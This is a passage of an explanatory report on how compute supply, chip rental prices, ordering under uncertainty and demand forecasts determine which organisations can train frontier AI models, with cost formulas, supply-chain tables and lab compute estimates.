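# How compute availability and demand forecasts shape which organisations can train frontier models

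## What a frontier model needs, and why computing capacity is ordered years ahead

Frontier models are general-purpose AI systems whose measured capability is at or near the best at a given date, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Few organisations own enough computing capacity ("compute") to build one and run it for customers. The work runs on accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A single model can use tens or hundreds of thousands of them, in data centres that draw hundreds of megawatts.

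Companies commit to computing capacity before they know how much of it they will use. Chip factories, and often data centres, take years to build, so a developer that wants a large block of chips in 2028 has to use a forecast of demand to persuade somebody to pay for it in 2026 or 2027. Some developers, such as Google and Meta, can pay from their companies' own profits. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent, either from hyperscalers (companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that run very large data centres) or from neoclouds (newer firms whose main business is renting out AI chips). In both cases, a developer loses customers and research time if it orders too little, and ordering too much wastes money, sometimes more than the company has.

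### Experiments, training runs and serving

A developer uses compute to experiment and find out which ideas work, to run the long computations that produce the models it releases (training runs), and to answer users' requests with the finished models (inference).

In the best-documented case, OpenAI spent less on compute for final training runs, the usual focus of public discussion, than on either serving models to users or other research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for smaller trial runs, generating artificial training data, and models that OpenAI never released. Serving cost another $1.8 billion, according to press reports collected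 by the research institute Epoch AI.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so Denain and Wu could make the same estimate for them. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, whose estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Final runs would also make up a larger share of operations performed than of spending, because experiments waste more chip time. Still, final runs took a minority of the spending at all three companies, despite their very different sizes, so a firm that can only just afford the final run cannot afford to develop the model unless it learns from others which experiments to skip.

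Inference, the computing used to serve a model, grows as the model gains customers. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, with the second figure inferred from a reported profit margin.

The same chips can often do any of these jobs, since all three consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reported that OpenAI abruptly shut down Sora, its video generator, in March 2026 to free scarce computing power for other work. However, a large training run needs many thousands of chips joined by very fast links, which serving capacity scattered over several sites does not offer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic may be unable to move chips to research when a cloud company uses those chips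 to host their models for its own customers.

It is less clear how freely a laboratory can move chips between research and deployment. Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher, has described the two as competing for the same capacity. A ChinaTalk reader objected that research teams get a budget set in advance and queue enough experiments to keep their chips constantly busy. One reader's comment is weak evidence, but if it is right, managers make the trade-off when they set the budget rather than hour by hour.

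### From operations to chips, money and power

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with decimals. Turning FLOP into a bill takes one formula, the same one that Denain and Wu used:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Peak is the speed on the chip's specification sheet. Utilisation is the share of peak that a real run achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Multiplying the chip-hours by a rental price gives the cost. Dividing the chip-hours by the run's length in hours gives the number of chips, and multiplying that by the power each chip draws gives the electrical load.

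A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second running at 40% utilisation, takes about 350 million chip-hours, or roughly 160,000 chips for 90 days. At $2 a chip-hour the run costs about $700 million, and at 1.4 kilowatts a chip it draws 225 megawatts.

The chip in this example is close to Nvidia's H100, a model from 2022, and $2 is a price from 2024, when Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid around $1.95. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that rents had risen, although most observers had expected them to keep falling as newer chips arrived. From 1 October 2026, the neocloud Nebius charged $4.50 an hour for an H100 on demand and $8.50 for a B200, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Putting those prices into the formula gives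 the following.

| | Original example | H100, late 2026 | Blackwell, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, operations per second | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Price per chip-hour | $2.00 | $4.50 | $8.50 |
| Power per chip | 1,400 W | 1,453 W | 2,090 W |
| Chip-hours | 347 million | 351 million | 139 million |
| Chips for 90 days | 161,000 | 163,000 | 64,000 |
| Cost | $0.7 billion | $1.6 billion | $1.2 billion |
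| Electrical load | 225 MW | 236 MW | 134 MW |

So with the better chip, the same run needs far fewer chips and much less power, but it costs 70% more than in the older example.

The last column rests on several assumptions. The power figure and the relative speed (2.53 times an H100) are Epoch AI's for the GB200, a Blackwell chip in a large liquid-cooled rack, while the price is for the closely related B200. Epoch AI derived the speed ratio from 8-bit arithmetic, but the table applies it to the H100's 16-bit speed. Training in 8-bit numbers would roughly double the theoretical peak. The power figure includes the server and its share of network and storage equipment, but not cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI accounts for those by multiplying by 1.1 to 1.7, which would bring the total load to between about 150 and 230 megawatts.

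Utilisation is the least certain of these numbers, and halving it doubles the cost. Forty per cent is high compared with the 15 to 35% that Denain and Wu assumed for the main phase of training at the Chinese firms, whose H800 chips have slower memory and links than the H100. For reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, they assumed only 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix.

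GPU rental prices can also vary widely. S&P Global Energy, which began publishing them daily in December 2026, notes that they depend on the chip's generation, the provider, the type of service and the contract. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, rents out spare capacity in its Colossus data centres. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs there, and Google pays $920 million a month for about 110,000. That works out at roughly $5.30 a chip-hour for Anthropic and $11.50 for Google, so buying in bulk evidently does not guarantee a price below the list price.

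At the three companies above, the final run accounted for 10 to 23% of research compute spending. At that ratio, a developer whose final run costs $1.2 billion would spend about $5 billion to $12 billion on research compute, not counting the cost of serving customers. The ratio comes from much smaller budgets and may not hold at that size.

### The supply chain and its lead times

An accelerator begins as a silicon wafer in a chip factory, usually one owned by TSMC of Taiwan. A packaging line then bonds the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data fast enough to keep it working. TSMC calls its version of this process CoWoS. Server makers build the packaged chips into racks. Meanwhile, developers have to find land, get permits, secure a grid connection or generators, and build the data centre. The capacity becomes usable only when both the racks and the data centre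 are ready.

Some of the waiting times below come from *Sold Out* (2026), published by the newsletter AI Central. It is a weaker source than the others, but its account agrees with theirs.

| Step | Lead time or state of the queue in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New chip factory | Two to three years | Hindustan Times |
| Production in existing factories | TSMC's 3-nanometre lines full through 2026; Samsung's 4-nanometre lines full through 2027 | AI Central |
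| Packaging | TSMC sold out to the end of 2026, with lead times running into 2027 | AI Central |
| High-bandwidth memory | Most 2026 supply sold; demand likely to exceed supply for at least three years | Hindustan Times |
| Land, grid connection and building | Different at every site, and often more than a year for a new one | |
| Installation | About six weeks to six months from the sale of a chip to its first use | Epoch AI |

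The site-related steps are hard to forecast because they have no common queue. They depend on the local utility and increasingly on local politics. By one count that Hindustan Times cites, opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data-centre projects in 2025. In April 2026, Maine legislators voted to ban new data centres above 20 megawatts until late 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill.

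Even so, chips looked scarcer than buildings in 2026. Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis, a research firm, told the same outlet that there were not enough chips to fill the data centres under construction. This was because suppliers had increased their investment more slowly than their customers. The five largest cloud companies had tripled their capital spending since 2024, while some 50 makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers, networking gear and cooling equipment had raised theirs by only half, and planned to invest less than a third as much as the cloud companies. TSMC was spending about a third of its sales on new factories and equipment, down from around half in 2022. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that supply was very tight and that there were "no shortcuts".

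A developer can shorten the wait by renting chips that somebody else ordered, but rental capacity also sells out in advance. SemiAnalysis found that in the spring of 2026 customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. By October, Nebius expected to sell everything it would bring into service in 2027 and expected the same for 2028, Ko reported in *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박*. Nebius sells capacity and so has an incentive to talk up demand, but prices support its account. Spot rents for the B200 rose 28% between May and November 2026, according to figures from the data firm Silicon Data in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Rents on 12-month contracts rose 22% and on 24-month contracts 14%. The smaller rise on longer contracts would fit with buyers and sellers expecting the shortage to ease somewhat, though not soon.

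### How much to order

Economists call this situation the newsvendor problem, after the seller who must buy the day's newspapers before learning how many people will want one. Let Q be the capacity ordered, D the actual demand, Cu the profit lost on each unit of demand the developer cannot meet, and Co the loss on each idle unit of capacity.

Now consider one more unit on top of Q. It earns Cu if demand exceeds Q and loses Co if demand does not. Ordering more pays as long as the expected gain is larger than the expected loss, so the best order is the one at which the two are equal:

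Cu × P(D > Q) = Co × P(D ≤ Q)

which rearranges to

P(D ≤ Q) = Cu ÷ (Cu + Co)

The right-hand side is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the percentile of the demand forecast to order. Suppose a unit of capacity costs 1 and brings in 2 when a customer uses it. Each missing unit forgoes a profit of 1 and each idle unit loses 1, so the ratio is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), and the developer should order the median forecast. If serving chips can switch to experiments, and the research done on an idle unit is worth 0.5, that unit loses only 0.5. The ratio rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5), and the developer should order the 67th percentile instead.

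When idle capacity is worth nothing, the formula reduces to the profit margin on sales. Epoch AI used a 40% margin for Anthropic in 2025, which would mean ordering only enough capacity for the 40th percentile of the demand forecast, well below the median. This margin is a rough guide because it is an average, not the profit on the last unit, and it covers only serving. Under this formula, a developer with thin margins should order cautiously even if it believes its own forecast, unless it has a good use for idle capacity.

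Ordering for a higher percentile of demand requires more extra chips when the forecast is more uncertain. Suppose the median forecast is 1 gigawatt, with a 90% chance that demand falls between half and double that. With a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of multiples), the 67th percentile is about 1.2 gigawatts. If the 90% range widens to between a quarter and four times the median, the 67th percentile rises to about 1.4 gigawatts. Greater uncertainty about demand is therefore a reason to order more chips, if idle ones have a decent second use.

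Research is one such use and subletting is another. Late in 2026 SpaceX cut its rates for smaller Blackwell clusters from around $15 an hour to $10 to $12, according to a SemiAnalysis report cited in Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. A tenant who paid the old rate and could sublet at the new one would lose only $3 to $5 on an idle hour. If a busy hour brought in twice its cost, the rule would point to between the 75th and 83rd percentile. Older chips have kept their value too. The head of Crusoe, another data-centre company, told reporters that H100s rented for more in October 2026 than when they first appeared in 2023, according to Ko.

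However, those resale prices come from a year of shortage, and a developer will most want to sublet when demand has fallen short of forecasts. If demand is weak everywhere, resale prices will have fallen too. The rule treats Co as fixed, but in practice it is largest in years of weak demand, which is when it matters.

The rule also ignores the risk of bankruptcy, which is a more serious omission. It maximises average profit across many possible futures, but only one of them will happen. A developer that orders at the 67th percentile of forecast demand will have some idle capacity two times out of three. The amount is usually small, but suppose the developer orders 100 units at a cost of 100 and finds customers for only 30. It takes in 60 and owes 100. The 70 idle units may produce research worth 35, but that research doesn't provide cash to pay the bill. A young company that counts the full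 value of research when deciding how much to order will choose an amount that makes sense on average but might bankrupt it.

Competition makes it harder to order the right amount, because the rule assumes a single seller whose order does not affect anyone else. If three developers each expect to win half of the same market, together they order capacity for one and a half times the demand, and a third of it sits idle even if their forecast for the whole market was perfect. Competition also makes ordering too little more damaging, because a customer who meets an outage may leave for good and the chips one developer reserves are unavailable to others. Kim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI used its capacity as a selling point in the spring of 2026, telling investors that it had far more compute than Anthropic, whose growth assumptions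 had been more conservative.

How much capacity a company can order also depends on how much it can finance. The formula may give 2 gigawatts when the company can finance only half a gigawatt. The lender's forecast then matters most, and a lender who shares none of the gains from a boom will look mostly at the bad outcomes. A hyperscaler with large profits from other businesses can order what its own forecast suggests, while a start-up with the same forecast cannot. Access to finance therefore explains much of why some organisations can train frontier models and others cannot.

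The textbook problem also allows only one order, but real buyers can add capacity later at a higher price. Google, which makes its own chips, described its deal with SpaceX as a short-term bridge, according to Dallas Express. When late capacity is available, each missing unit costs the buyer the premium for renting it at short notice rather than the whole lost sale, so the first order can be smaller. In 2026, however, the premium was high and most late capacity was taken.

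Suppliers face the same calculation, and the capacity they choose to build limits how much everyone else can buy. TSMC earned a gross margin of 68% in the second quarter of 2026, according to AI Central. Under the plain rule, a margin that high would justify building well beyond the median forecast, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has urged TSMC to "just build more capacity". But TSMC's caution is easier to understand given that a chip factory has to keep making money for many years after the present rush, and its owner cannot use idle production lines for AI research.

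### Who carries the risk: contracts and accounting terms

The contract determines who bears the cost of unused capacity. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the capacity. The buyer therefore carries the risk of idle chips, while the supplier's remaining risk is that the buyer will be unable to pay. The supplier can also show lenders a predictable income. Nebius borrowed about $775 million in July 2026 against installed GPUs and the payments that customers had contracted to make, Asianet Newsable reports.

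Not every large deal works like that. An exit clause can make the buyer's firm commitment much smaller than the headline figure. Under Google's agreement with SpaceX, as Dallas Express describes it, the full fee of $920 million a month began in October 2026. If SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by 30 September, Google could end the deal after a one-month grace period or accept fewer chips at a proportionally lower fee. After 31 December, either side may leave on 90 days' notice. Google is therefore committed to about six months at the full rate, or $5.5 billion. Sen puts Anthropic's commitment to SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but also reports Musk's remark that the agreements are fairly short-term and that either party can end them.

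A supplier's backlog is the value of signed contracts it has not yet delivered, which company accounts report as remaining performance obligations. Google Cloud's backlog was roughly $460 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to AI Central, or nearly six years of sales at that quarter's revenue of just over $20 billion. Backlog is firmer than a forecast because customers have signed contracts, but they base those contracts on their own forecasts. If a developer has ordered too much and cannot pay, its supplier's backlog shrinks.

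Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, buildings and power equipment. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus capex. A developer that rents its chips can report little capex while owing tens of billions in future rent. The capex appears in its supplier's accounts, so neither company's accounts show the whole financial position.

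The most confusing figure is the run rate, which is recent revenue or spending multiplied up to a full year (a month times twelve, or a quarter times four). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives as close to $40 billion annualised. When a company is growing quickly, its run rate at the end of a year is far above its actual revenue for that year. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was about $4.5 billion, but its run rate was $9 billion at the end of that year and had passed $30 billion by April 2026. Orders for 2027 and 2028 depend on how long such growth lasts, which a run rate doesn't measure because it is based only on the latest month or quarter.

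## Forecasts of training scale and cost, checked against later models

A developer deciding how many chips to order for 2028 has to guess how large its training runs will be by then. Two forecasts from 2024 can inform that guess. One extended the past growth in training costs, and the other estimated how large a run the supply of electricity, chips and data would permit by 2030. Later estimates make it possible to check parts of both forecasts, but the check is not very independent, because Epoch AI publishes most of those estimates and its researchers worked on both forecasts.

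### What a final run costs

When a training run ends, somebody still owns the chips. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, therefore charged each run only for the value its chips lost along the way, plus electricity. They assumed that chips lose value because newer ones do more work per dollar, which takes about 28% off a chip's worth each year. The hardware part of the formula is

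cost = value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the 28% loss expressed as a continuous rate. The value per chip includes the chip's share of the server and network. By this calculation, a 90-day run uses up about 8% of the hardware's value.

The team applied the method to 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. The cost of a final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Costs based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average but grew at almost the same rate, 2.5 times a year. The most expensive model in the set was OpenAI's GPT-4, at $40 million. Extending the trend from GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives a cost of about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Across the interval,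 the projected cost ranges from under $600 million, if growth is 2.0 times a year, to $2.3 billion, if it is 2.9.

Costs have probably grown faster since 2020, at about 3.5 times a year by a later estimate. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives a range of 2 to 3.5 times a year. The higher figure is consistent with two Epoch AI trends cited in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about five times a year since 2020, and performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives cost growth of about 3.4 times a year. At 3.5 times a year, the cost of training a frontier model would rise from GPT-4's $40 million to $1 billion in the autumn of 2025, a year earlier than on the original trend.

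The formula is now less accurate in one respect, because it assumes chips lose value on a schedule they no longer follow. H100 rents are above their 2023 level, so a developer that trained on its own chips in 2026 lost little to depreciation, while one that rented chips paid more. The ownership and rental methods gave similar estimates of cost growth up to 2023, but they could give quite different costs for a 2026 run.

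### How large a run could be by 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) projected training compute rather than cost, and examined what might physically prevent its growth from continuing. The compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, a run at the end of the decade would take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵.

Epoch AI based its electricity estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained using 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s with 27 megawatts of installed power. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Power would then have to rise only about 200-fold, to roughly 6 gigawatts.

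Epoch AI estimated that one company could have about 8 gigawatts for a single training run in 2030, spread over many sites. It assumed that American data-centre capacity would grow 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts to about 90 in 2030, and that other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. The company would have a third of this and put 80% of its share into the run. Varying the assumptions gave a range of 2 to 45 gigawatts for the run.

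Epoch AI based its chip estimate on manufacturers' planned expansion of packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and set aside chips for rival laboratories and for serving models. For data, it started from about 500 trillion words of text on the indexed web, then allowed for growth, repeated use of the same text, and images, video and audio. The last limit was latency, the unavoidable delay in each step of training. The steps have to happen one after another, and although extra chips can process more data within a step, this helps little beyond some point.

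| Limit | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest possible run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (fragments of text or other media) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Not a matter of supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

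An H100-equivalent is a unit that counts chips by their computing speed relative to Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely feasible, and that power would limit training scale first, followed by chips.

Showing that a run of that size is feasible does not show that it is likely, because somebody would also have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, used the figure to argue that no academic group, open-source group or start-up could raise the money for frontier training. That follows only if the leading developers scale up as far as physics and supply chains allow. Belfield acknowledged that better algorithms or a failure of scaling would weaken the case.

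### Training runs since the forecasts

The largest published estimate of training compute for any model is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 gives almost exactly that number for that month. Cottier and colleagues' cost trend is also close, giving about $310 million for July 2025. A run of this size costs about $700 million at the older rental price of $2 per chip-hour, or around $350 million after halving it to match their measure. A run with a lot of reinforcement learning would cost more because it uses chips less efficiently.

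One model on the line is weak support, and OpenAI's next flagship fell below it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that is 1.2 to 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and probably used less compute in its final run. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to scale up post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to carry out tasks, and that market pressure left little time to do so. OpenAI's spending on research compute still grew, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 probably needed more compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, so the size of the final run had become a poor guide to the total compute needed to develop a new model.

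Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there is no public estimate of training compute for it or for the other closed models of 2026. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that its data on closed frontier models is limited from early 2025 onwards.

OpenAI's total computing power is easier to track than its individual training runs because the company has disclosed how much power its data centres can draw. That capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. After accounting for better chips, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that computing power grew about fourfold in each year, the same rate as the training trend. If OpenAI had used all its chips for a single training run in late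 2025, at 40% utilisation, they could have performed about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, ten times the total for Grok 4. A shortage of chips therefore doesn't explain why no model has a higher training compute estimate than Grok 4.

The 2030 figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP also remains achievable. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the largest run needs to be only about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026 to meet it. It is not publicly known whether any developer has reached that scale.

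Epoch AI's assumptions about power now look too cautious. It had expected American AI data centres to have about 30 gigawatts of capacity in total by 2030. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, recorded in August, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel put the capacity added worldwide in 2026 alone at about the same amount. His figure covers the whole world rather than one country, but it is for a date four years earlier. Chips were also scarcer than buildings in 2026, which differs from the order of bottlenecks Epoch AI had expected.

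In spring 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a single training run would cost close to $1 billion within the year. Published figures don't show whether any final run has cost that much. The final runs for all the models OpenAI released over roughly the next twelve months cost about $500 million in total, so his forecast was probably early for OpenAI. At late-2026 chip rental prices, even repeating Grok 4's training run would cost more than $1 billion, but that would be because of higher rental prices rather than a larger run.

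### What a newcomer would have to pay for

The final training run is a small part of compute spending. At OpenAI, those $500 million were roughly 7% of the $6.8 billion it spent on compute in 2024, including serving. These figures are uncertain because they come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, with the last quarter projected. They also presumably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. The documents listed $1 billion for research compute, amortized over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years, so it counted $2 billion for 2024.

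Cottier and colleagues also allowed for experiments, but far fewer. They assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, whereas OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost ten times as much as its final runs. The two ratios measure different things, because the first covers work towards one model and the second includes general research and unreleased models. A company that wants to stay at the frontier has to pay for all of that, so the higher ratio is the better guide to the cost of entry.

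Staff are another large expense. For four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, researchers and engineers accounted for 29 to 49% of development costs, counting shares as part of their pay.

Somebody also has to buy the hardware before the first run begins. The chips, servers and network that trained GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million, 20 times the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues attributed to the run. A developer that rents avoids this payment, but the hardware's owner has to make it. The factor of 20 overlaps with the earlier factor of 10 because the same chips also run the experiments, so multiplying the two would count some hardware twice.

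OpenAI's compute bill has grown quickly since then. Press reports put its cloud spending at $16 billion in 2025, which Epoch AI thinks was split about evenly between research and serving. OpenAI committed to roughly $50 billion for 2026. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a commentator's essay, says that building a leading model costs billions of dollars and that only five companies have been able to spend that much.

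### Who owns the chips and who uses them

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the most, about a quarter of the world total, largely because of its own TPU chips. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems.

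OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, while Google and Meta use theirs partly for advertising and recommendations, and Google also supplies cloud customers. Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power five leading laboratories used in December 2025, for research and serving models combined, are therefore more useful than chip ownership figures for judging who can train frontier models.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents, median | 90% interval |
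|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The median estimates for the five laboratories add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Suppliers had sold roughly 20 million by then, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The five laboratories therefore used between 38% and 51% of working capacity. The rest served smaller developers, open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), recommendation systems, scientific work and other uses.

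Counting the developers that have trained models above a given size is harder. Governments have used 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold for extra scrutiny, and when Belfield wrote in September 2024, no known training run had passed it. xAI has since passed it with Grok 4, and cluster estimates for GPT-4.5 indicate that OpenAI almost certainly has too. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP adds Meta, which passed that level with Llama 3.1. These counts are minimums because they include only developers whose models' training compute someone has been able to estimate. Epoch AI's projections of the number of models have the same limitation. It warns that well below the frontier, at 10²³ FLOP for example, the true number of published models could be four times as high.

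Computing capacity is a better guide to which laboratories could pass the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. All five could have done so in 2025 without much difficulty. Even SpaceXAI, with the smallest fleet in the table, could perform that much computation in about five days at 40% utilisation, or in seven weeks with a tenth of its chips.

### Two companies with most of the world's compute?

Patel forecast on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI and Anthropic would control most of the world's usable computing power towards the end of 2028. He based this partly on contracts they had already signed. Each had about 2 gigawatts or less at the start of 2026 and would have more than 5 by the end of the year, which meant taking about 30% of all the capacity added that year. The deals signed for 2027 implied a share of 40 to 50%. He also argued that the two could outbid everyone else, because a megawatt of compute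 costs roughly $10 million to $15 million a year and Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million from one.

However, his own numbers do not quite add up to a majority. The two companies had about 3.3 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI thinks was 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute, so the world had around 20 gigawatts. Patel expected the world to add roughly 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, for a total of about 170 by the end of 2028. Half of that is 85. The two companies would have about 35 at the end of 2027, so they would need to add another 50 in 2028, about 70% of that year's additions.

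Patel answers that newer chips do much more work per watt, so recent purchases should count for more. This lowers the share of additions the two companies would need in 2028, but never below half, because they will have taken no more than half in any earlier year and rivals buy the new chips too. The forecast therefore depends on a 2028 share that nobody has contracted for. When the host suggested 100 gigawatts for the two companies, Patel said this "may be a little difficult". Compute might have to cost $25 million to $50 million a megawatt before others gave up that much, and Google, Meta and Amazon might not want to sell. He also thought that regulation and delayed releases could hold back the revenue needed to pay for it.

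Epoch AI projected a similar result, but later. If the two companies have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples, they will have 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. They would pass half in 2029. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* listed compute spending as growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, while the computing power of new chips sold was growing 2.5 times a year, so both companies were still gaining share. But once the two hold most of the total, they can grow only as fast as the industry does. Epoch AI calculated that for them to keep quadrupling after that, worldwide capital spending on AI would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thought this feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

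### How quickly last year's capability becomes cheap

All these costs apply to whatever is the frontier at the time. Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, and better chips reduce the price of that compute. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, while performance per dollar keeps rising by 49%. Matching a model that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $220 million in a year's time and $50 million in two. If spending at the frontier grew 3.5 times a year, the newest model would meanwhile cost $3.5 billion and then $12 billion. (Rising rents in 2026 slowed the fall in costs, at least for developers that rent.)

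The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures, according to Epoch AI. Those models can run on a single card, but training them still took a much larger cluster. Followers can learn directly from the leaders' models. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax, which spent only $141 million on research compute in a year, had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, according to Anthropic.

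The remaining gap is widest on hard tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. In a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models, tested with their safeguards off, finished six or seven times in ten. In a separate test of 41 software vulnerabilities, the best closed models achieved the most serious kind of attack on about 20, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

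A company that can do without that last margin of capability does not need a frontier training budget. It can rent a rack of Nvidia chips and download Kimi's weights, and Patel says it can soon earn more than the compute costs. This alternative also limits how far OpenAI and Anthropic can outbid others for chips. Patel says that when the two companies hold back their best models, cheaper models become competitive again and the two companies' revenue per megawatt stalls or falls.

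## Forecasts of data-centre spending in 2026 and 2027

OpenAI and Anthropic can rent only capacity that somebody has paid to build. The biggest spenders, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta, expect combined capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, mainly for data centres and the equipment inside them. Chipmakers, lenders and AI developers plan around forecasts of that total, which have mostly been too low so far. Higher spending than forecast doesn't establish whether customers want all the capacity, because the companies can spend the money long before anyone uses what it buys.

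### Four ways to make a forecast

The simplest way to forecast spending is to add up what the companies say they will spend. Each of the four gives investors a rough estimate for the year, called guidance, and updates it every quarter. Fitzgerald (2026) adds up this guidance in *Follow the CAPEX*, on his site Platformonomics. As of January 2026, the total was at least $640 billion. Guidance is well informed because the companies know what they have ordered, but it rarely gives numbers beyond the current year.

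Analysts can also forecast spending from the number of chips that factories can make. They estimate how many wafers the packaging lines can handle, multiply by the number of working processors per wafer and the price of each, and add the cost of buildings and other equipment. Nvidia's revenue forecast depends partly on supply. In November 2026 it said that revenue would grow by 75% in its 2028 financial year, which runs from February 2027 to January 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that Nvidia raised this from 70% because of stronger demand and extra manufacturing capacity that it expected to secure.

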